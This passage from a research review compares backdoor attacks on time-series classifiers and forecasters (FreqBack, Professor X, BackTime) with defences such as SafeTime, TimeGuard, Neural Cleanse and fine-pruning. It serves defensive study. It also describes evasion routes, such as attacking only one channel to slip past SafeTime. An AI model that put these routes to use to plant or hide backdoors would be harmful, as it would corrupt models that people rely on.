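3. Flag channels whose shapes repeat more than expected, without letting a channel contribute to the template that tests it.
4. Check whether the repetition remains after other channels have explained the flagged channel's normal behaviour.
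5. Replace all the training targets of flagged channels with estimates from unflagged ones.

The comparison with other days is necessary because sensor data repeats naturally. In the electricity data, a clean segment's typical correlation with the next day's segment ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on where the attack had placed its targets. When Obioma and colleagues scored unusual moments without regard to the time of day, false flags on the poisoned series rose from 124 to 394. Without the comparison between channels, they rose to 965.

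SafeTime found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels in five traffic, weather and electricity datasets poisoned by the BackTime and TDBA attacks. On clean versions of the same datasets, it wrongly flagged 16 of 1,177 channels. Eight of these were among the 21 channels of weather data, where SafeTime raised the average forecast error by 4.4%.

The nominal chance of any false flag in a clean dataset was 0.3%, yet four of the five clean datasets had at least two false flags. Obioma and colleagues say that their thresholds do not guarantee an error rate. The thresholds rely on a simple noise model that real sensor data evidently does not fit, and the same mismatch would affect a spectral test.

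### An attacker who knows the detector

Obioma and colleagues also gave an attacker SafeTime's algorithm, its settings and the exact data. The attacker could run the detector on each attempt and redraw the planted values in any channel it flagged. After six rounds, SafeTime still found 351 of 352 attacked channels. Retraining on the corrected targets removed at least 97.9% of the backdoor's effect.

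An attacker can evade SafeTime by attacking only the channel it missed. When the attacker restored the other 95 attacked electricity channels and left only that one attacked, the trigger raised attack success by 54 to 57 percentage points before the defence and 50 to 56 after it. A second attack, on one traffic channel with few events and a small trigger, also evaded the defence, but its effect was only 14 points. SafeTime is therefore weakest when an attacker needs to control just one sensor.

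SafeTime still flagged all 107 attacked channels in a traffic dataset after Obioma and colleagues removed the trigger and left the false future values, so the form of the trigger should matter little. SafeTime could probably find a forecasting attack designed with a spectral trigger, although they did not test one. It would not help with Professor X or FreqBack's original attack, because those target classifiers, whose training data contains labels and no false future values.

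### A frequency-designed trigger in forecasting

*TimeGuard* comes closer to testing a spectral trigger. Its method looks for windows that are unusually similar to others in the same channel, giving most weight to the point where history meets future, which is where BackTime places its trigger and target. A second test uses a model to reconstruct the history from the future. This should be harder for poisoned windows because the attacker designs the link from trigger to target to work only forwards. Training starts with the windows that pass both tests, so the defender needs no clean subset.

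The experiments included a forecasting version of FreqBack. On traffic data, the average distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's target rose from 14.7 without a defence to 57.8 with TimeGuard, while the error on clean inputs stayed at 17.6. But this version uses one trigger for all series, and a similarity test should find that kind of repetition. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how TimeGuard would handle FreqBack's original triggers, which differ from series to series.

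Checking inputs after deployment was much harder. *TimeGuard* reports results for three detectors that alter the input or the model's parameters and measure how the forecast changes. The best averaged an AUROC of 0.551 against a fixed random trigger and BackTime. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

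## Do defences that test or repair the model work against spectral triggers?

Someone who receives a finished model has no poisoned training data to examine, but they can test the model for a backdoor or alter it to try to remove one. Most methods for doing this come from image research, and each depends on an assumption about how triggers behave. Huang and colleagues tested three of these methods against FreqBack, and Liu and colleagues tested four against Professor X. Both teams used Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning.

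### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that moves nearly all clean inputs into that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. An anomaly index measures how far a pattern's size is from the median, relative to the typical spread, and the usual cut-off is 2. The defender can then try to remove the backdoor by adding the reconstructed pattern to clean samples and training the model to label them correctly.

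Whether a trigger counts as small depends on how the defender measures it. Neural Cleanse normally penalises the total absolute change across the input, which favours compact patches. That total is about 6.4 for the 12 Hz ripple from the opening example and 0.5 for a single spike with the same energy, so the search would treat the ripple as almost 13 times larger. If the search penalised changes to the spectrum instead, it would treat the spike as larger.

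FreqBack also violates the assumption in trigger reconstruction that one pattern works on every input, since it fits a new trigger to each series. Professor X has a trigger for every class, so the reconstructed patterns could all be similarly small and none would stand out.

Liu and colleagues plotted the anomaly index for clean and backdoored models and concluded that Professor X easily bypasses Neural Cleanse. One of their datasets has only three classes, which is very few for an outlier test. Huang and colleagues avoided such datasets because they can give faulty results.

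Huang and colleagues report Neural Cleanse results for 15 combinations of three datasets and five models, all with a single target class. Neural Cleanse found FreqBack's target three times, named the wrong class three times and found nothing nine times. It did about as badly against TSBA, whose generator works on the waveform, and found the target four times. Its failure against FreqBack therefore can't be attributed to the spectral design.

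Neural Cleanse performed poorly even with looser thresholds. Huang and colleagues found time-series triggers hard to reconstruct, so they required a reconstructed pattern to succeed only 90% of the time and lowered the anomaly cut-off to 0.8. A cut-off this low could produce many false alarms. If a clean model's pattern sizes were normally distributed, about 21% of classes would fall more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. A clean model with eight classes would have at least one class below that cut-off about 85% of the time.

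That calculation is rough because the sizes may not be normally distributed and eight values give a poor estimate of their spread. Huang and colleagues report no results for clean models, so their experiment shows only how often Neural Cleanse identifies the right target when a backdoor is present, not whether it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Guiding the reconstruction with the frequency heatmap

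Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive defence that uses knowledge of how FreqBack works. It adds a penalty to Neural Cleanse for the distance between the reconstructed pattern's spectrum and the frequency heatmap that guides FreqBack's triggers.

This raised the number of correctly identified targets from 3 to 10 out of 15. The defence found four of five targets on the smartwatch data and all five on the gesture data, but only one of five on the epilepsy data. The gesture result is unlikely to be luck, because a random guess among eight classes would be right only one time in eight.

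Unlearning did not reliably remove the backdoor, even after the target had been found. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for those ten cases. The "before" figures come from their main experiments.

| Dataset and model | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch, BiRNN | 100% → 91% | 89% → 67% |
| Smartwatch, LSTM | 100% → 42% | 84% → 77% |
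| Smartwatch, CNN | 98% → 76% | 79% → 77% |
| Smartwatch, TCN | 100% → 100% | 92% → 90% |
| Gestures, BiRNN | 100% → 95% | 86% → 80% |
| Gestures, LSTM | 92% → 41% | 63% → 55% |
| Gestures, CNN | 100% → 98% | 74% → 61% |
| Gestures, TCN | 100% → 0% | 88% → 32% |
| Gestures, DynamicConv | 94% → 34% | 77% → 61% |
| Epilepsy, CNN | 100% → 91% | 95% → 82% |

Attack success stayed above 90% in five of the ten cases. It fell to zero only for the TCN on gestures, where the repair also removed most of the model's accuracy. The repair achieved the best compromise on the two LSTMs, which lost six to eight points of accuracy while attack success fell to just over 40%. The test sets contain only 55 to 88 series, so differences of a few points mean little.

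The failures probably occur because unlearning trains the model to ignore one reconstructed pattern, while FreqBack can use a different trigger for each series. The reconstructed pattern may resemble the average trigger closely enough to reveal the target class without covering all the individual triggers.

An attacker who expected this defence could also design the trigger without the heatmap. In FreqBack's ablation, this lowered attack success by less than one point on average. The heatmap might then be a poor guide to the trigger, but Huang and colleagues did not test the adaptive defence against that version of the attack.

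### Mixing inputs

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It mixes a suspicious input with several clean ones and looks at how much the predictions vary. Mixing normally makes a model less certain, but if a trigger still works in the mixtures, the model will keep predicting the target class with confidence. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

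where $p_i$ is the probability of class *i*. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

STRIP might detect a fixed tone. Averaging a series that contains the 12 Hz ripple with a clean one halves the ripple's contribution to the 12 Hz coefficient, from 5 to 2.5, but keeps its phase. Every mixture therefore contains the same weakened tone, and STRIP would detect the trigger if the model still responds to it.

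Mixing more easily disrupts the amplitudes that Professor X copies. In the earlier example, the attack changed a coefficient's amplitude to 5.2. If the defender averages that series with a clean one whose amplitude at the same frequency is 10, the result can be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.6, depending on the two phases. Different clean series give different amplitudes, so mixing can remove the consistent amplitude that the model learned to recognise.

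Liu and colleagues' result fits this explanation. They tested STRIP on EEGNet with all three datasets and found similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered EEG. They give no detection rate. They also did not check whether the trigger still worked after mixing, so it is uncertain why STRIP failed.

Huang and colleagues did not test STRIP on FreqBack. Because FreqBack fits each trigger to a particular series, mixing in other series, as STRIP does, could weaken the trigger too.

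### Looking for separate groups inside the model

Spectral Signatures examines training samples through the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes before its final prediction. The defender takes all samples with the same label and finds the direction *v* in which their representations vary most. Each sample then gets the score

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

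where $h_i$ is its representation and $\bar h$ is the average. The method assumes that the trigger moves poisoned samples far enough along this direction to give them unusually high scores.

That assumption is most likely to hold when the poisoned samples have wrong labels, because they then have both a trigger and the features of another class. Professor X keeps the correct labels, so its poisoned samples share the real features of clean samples with the same label. EEG also differs greatly between people, so the main direction of variation could reflect those differences instead of the trigger.

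Liu and colleagues compared the Spectral Signatures scores of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned segments for EEGNet and found no clear separation on any of the three datasets. This is reasonable evidence against using Spectral Signatures to detect Professor X, but it comes from plotted distributions, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned segments a defender would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

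### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. It is based on the assumption that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger. The defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then retrains the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

A spectral trigger could break this assumption by activating neurons that the normal task also uses. FreqBack targets frequencies the model is already sensitive to, and Professor X changes the strength of natural oscillations. If the neurons that detect these frequencies also help to classify clean signals, the defender cannot remove them without damaging the model. Neither team measured how much these two groups of neurons overlap.

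Huang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons and retrained the models for ten epochs (passes through the training set). For recurrent and self-attention models, they pruned individual weights instead. The table gives averages over five models for FreqBack with random target labels.

| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96% → 67% | 84% → 80% |
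| Greenhouse gases | 96% → 63% | 94% → 83% |
| Stock prices | 98% → 71% | 37% → 37% |
| Epilepsy | 94% → 70% | 94% → 74% |
| Smartwatch | 93% → 76% | 82% → 74% |
| Gestures | 91% → 59% | 80% → 52% |
| Eye state | 99% → 93% | 95% → 89% |

FreqBack's resistance is partial. Its average success rate fell from 95% to 71%, while clean accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. With a single target class, its success rate fell from 99% to 80% (59% to 95% across datasets). Huang and colleagues call this strong resistance, which is fair compared with other attacks. After the same treatment, PGD succeeded 57% of the time with random labels, and TSBA 53% with a single target.

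Retraining did little to remove the backdoor. With random labels, FreqBack's average success was 68% after pruning alone and 71% after pruning and retraining, so retraining recovered clean accuracy but slightly strengthened the attack. The defender in this experiment could retrain on the training set, which someone who receives only a finished model would not normally have.

These figures are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the test triggers after the repair. If they did, some of the remaining attack success could come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability. If they reused the old triggers, recomputed ones might succeed more often.

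Liu and colleagues found that the success rate of the Professor X attack on EEGNet dropped only slightly until they had pruned about 70% of the neurons, and they concluded that fine-pruning is ineffective. But they tested only this compact network, which may have few neurons to spare for a separate backdoor, and they describe pruning without the retraining step that fine-pruning includes.

In feature shift tuning, the defender replaces the model's final layer, which maps the hidden representation to a predicted class, with a newly initialised one, then retrains the whole network on a little clean data. The method depends on these steps breaking the link between the trigger and the target class while the network relearns its normal task.

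Huang and colleagues tested feature shift tuning with 2% of the clean data and 40 epochs. They report that it either left FreqBack's success high or greatly reduced clean accuracy. But 2% of the gesture dataset's 352 training series is seven, fewer than its eight classes. A large loss of accuracy would be unsurprising there even if the model had no backdoor, so this is a weak test of the method. Liu and colleagues did not try feature shift tuning on Professor X.

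### Pruning when the defender has the trigger

Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, got much better results on EEG by choosing the weights to prune according to their contribution to the attack. They measure this with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a shared result among participants. If *N* is the set of all neurons and *v*(*S*) is the attack success with only the subset *S* in use, the value of neuron *i* is

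$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in attack success when neuron *i* joins the subset. The formula averages this change over all the orders in which the neurons could be added.

Calculating the Shapley value of every neuron would take far too long, so Li and colleagues divide the network into 4 large groups and 16 smaller ones, which leaves at most 65,536 subsets to test. They multiply each weight by the Shapley values of its two groups and prune the weights with the highest products. They then retrain the network, keeping the pruned weights fixed, and prune more if a combined measure of loss, attack success and accuracy is still too high.

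One test used Spatialspectral-Backdoor, an attack that changes the amplitude of a chosen frequency but not its phase. The table gives the results for two networks.

| Infection rate | EEGNet, attack success | EEGNet, clean accuracy | ShallowConvNet, attack success | ShallowConvNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% → 10% | 90% → 82% | 85% → 10% | 87% → 84% |
| 10% | 90% → 11% | 90% → 80% | 89% → 12% | 87% → 80% |
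| 15% | 93% → 19% | 90% → 79% | 96% → 18% | 87% → 77% |
| 20% | 99% → 26% | 90% → 78% | 99% → 22% | 87% → 72% |

On a two-class task, a model with 80% accuracy misclassifies roughly 20% of the other class's trials as the target class, so most of the remaining attack success could be ordinary errors. The spectral trigger was only slightly harder to remove than others. Averaged over the four infection rates, its success on EEGNet after pruning was 17%, compared with 14% for both narrow pulses and a BadNets trigger.

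But calculating attack success for this defence requires triggered samples and knowledge of the target class, which a defender usually lacks. The method could help someone who has caught an attack in use and wants to repair the model, but it cannot discover an unknown trigger. A defender with triggered samples could also try retraining the model on them with correct labels.

Li and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-pruning against the narrow pulses. With EEGNet on one motor-imagery dataset, it lowered attack success from 92% to 49%, but clean accuracy fell from 90% to 56%. Since the task has two classes, the repaired model did little better than guessing, so the lower attack success was of no practical use.

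### Defences during the training of forecasting models

A defender who trains the model can try to stop it from learning the backdoor. *TimeGuard* compares ten existing training-phase defences on FreqBack-TSF, its forecasting version of FreqBack. The attack poisons 30% of the channels in a traffic dataset, with poisoning events at 3% of the time steps. Each model forecasts 12 steps from the previous 12.

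The table gives average errors over three forecasting models. A good defence keeps the error on clean inputs low and moves triggered forecasts far from the attacker's target.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| IMS (trigger reconstruction) | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 18.6 | 15.1 |
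| Fine-tuning | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| PDB | 19.5 | 26.0 |
| TimeGuard | 17.6 | 57.8 |

Spectral Signatures and trigger reconstruction had almost no effect. *TimeGuard* attributes this to dilution, because these methods assess all channels together and most channels are clean. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and PDB, another defence applied during training, helped somewhat but need verified clean data.

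Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns the normal task, so poisoned samples should have unusually low loss early in training. This assumption does not hold well in forecasting. In an experiment with the BackTime attack on weather data, the losses of clean and poisoned samples became similar within the first few epochs. Overlapping windows make the two kinds of sample even harder to tell apart.

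TimeGuard avoids dilution by deciding separately for each channel of each window whether to train on it. The model first trains for ten epochs on the windows that pass the similarity and reverse-prediction tests described earlier. Over the next 90 epochs, the training pool grows to half of the data. To enter, a window must have a low loss and differ from the windows still outside the pool.

Making the decision by channel is essential. When the researchers applied the same method to whole windows, the distance from BackTime's target fell from 39.3 to 14.9, barely above the 14.2 without a defence. They did not repeat this ablation with FreqBack-TSF.

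TimeGuard's result against FreqBack-TSF is the best in the table, but the distance from the attacker's target does not show whether the triggered forecasts are correct. Against a fixed random trigger, the distance rose to 104.7, about six times the normal forecasting error, so the trigger may still have disrupted the forecasts.

Fine-pruning left FreqBack-TSF's triggered forecasts further from the target (23.5) than BackTime's (19.7), though not as far as a random trigger's (31.6). This suggests that FreqBack-TSF was not unusually hard to counter, but the comparison covers only one dataset for it.

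In *TimeGuard*, STRIP and two other input detectors performed poorly on forecasts, but the paper did not test them against a spectral trigger. STRIP was also slow, taking 278 seconds to check 200 samples of traffic data, compared with 2.5 seconds for forecasting alone.

### How well do the forecasting defences hold up?

Obioma and colleagues compared TimeGuard with their own method, SafeTime, which searches for planted future values, on five datasets and six forecasting models. The table shows the share of triggered forecasts that were closer to the attacker's target than to the true values.

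| Attack | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | TimeGuard | SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 15% | 80% | 31% | 14% |
| TDBA | 36% | 54% | 55% | 32% |

TimeGuard worked fairly well against BackTime on the traffic data, but BackTime's attack success was still 69% on the weather data. TimeGuard gave no protection against TDBA. This may be because TDBA varies the delay between the trigger and the false values, while TimeGuard's similarity test focuses on the point where the history meets the forecast. TimeGuard's strong result against FreqBack-TSF may therefore depend on the false values starting immediately after the trigger.

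Obioma and colleagues did not test SafeTime on FreqBack-TSF. The most similar attack they tested was IFBA, which uses spectral consistency to choose the channels and times to poison but generates the trigger with a recurrent network. SafeTime found 355 of the 356 channels that IFBA attacked. On the default forecasting model, the trigger raised attack success by 58 to 96 percentage points before the defence and by at most 5 afterwards. But the repair raised forecasting error on clean inputs by 5% to 32% on four of the five datasets.
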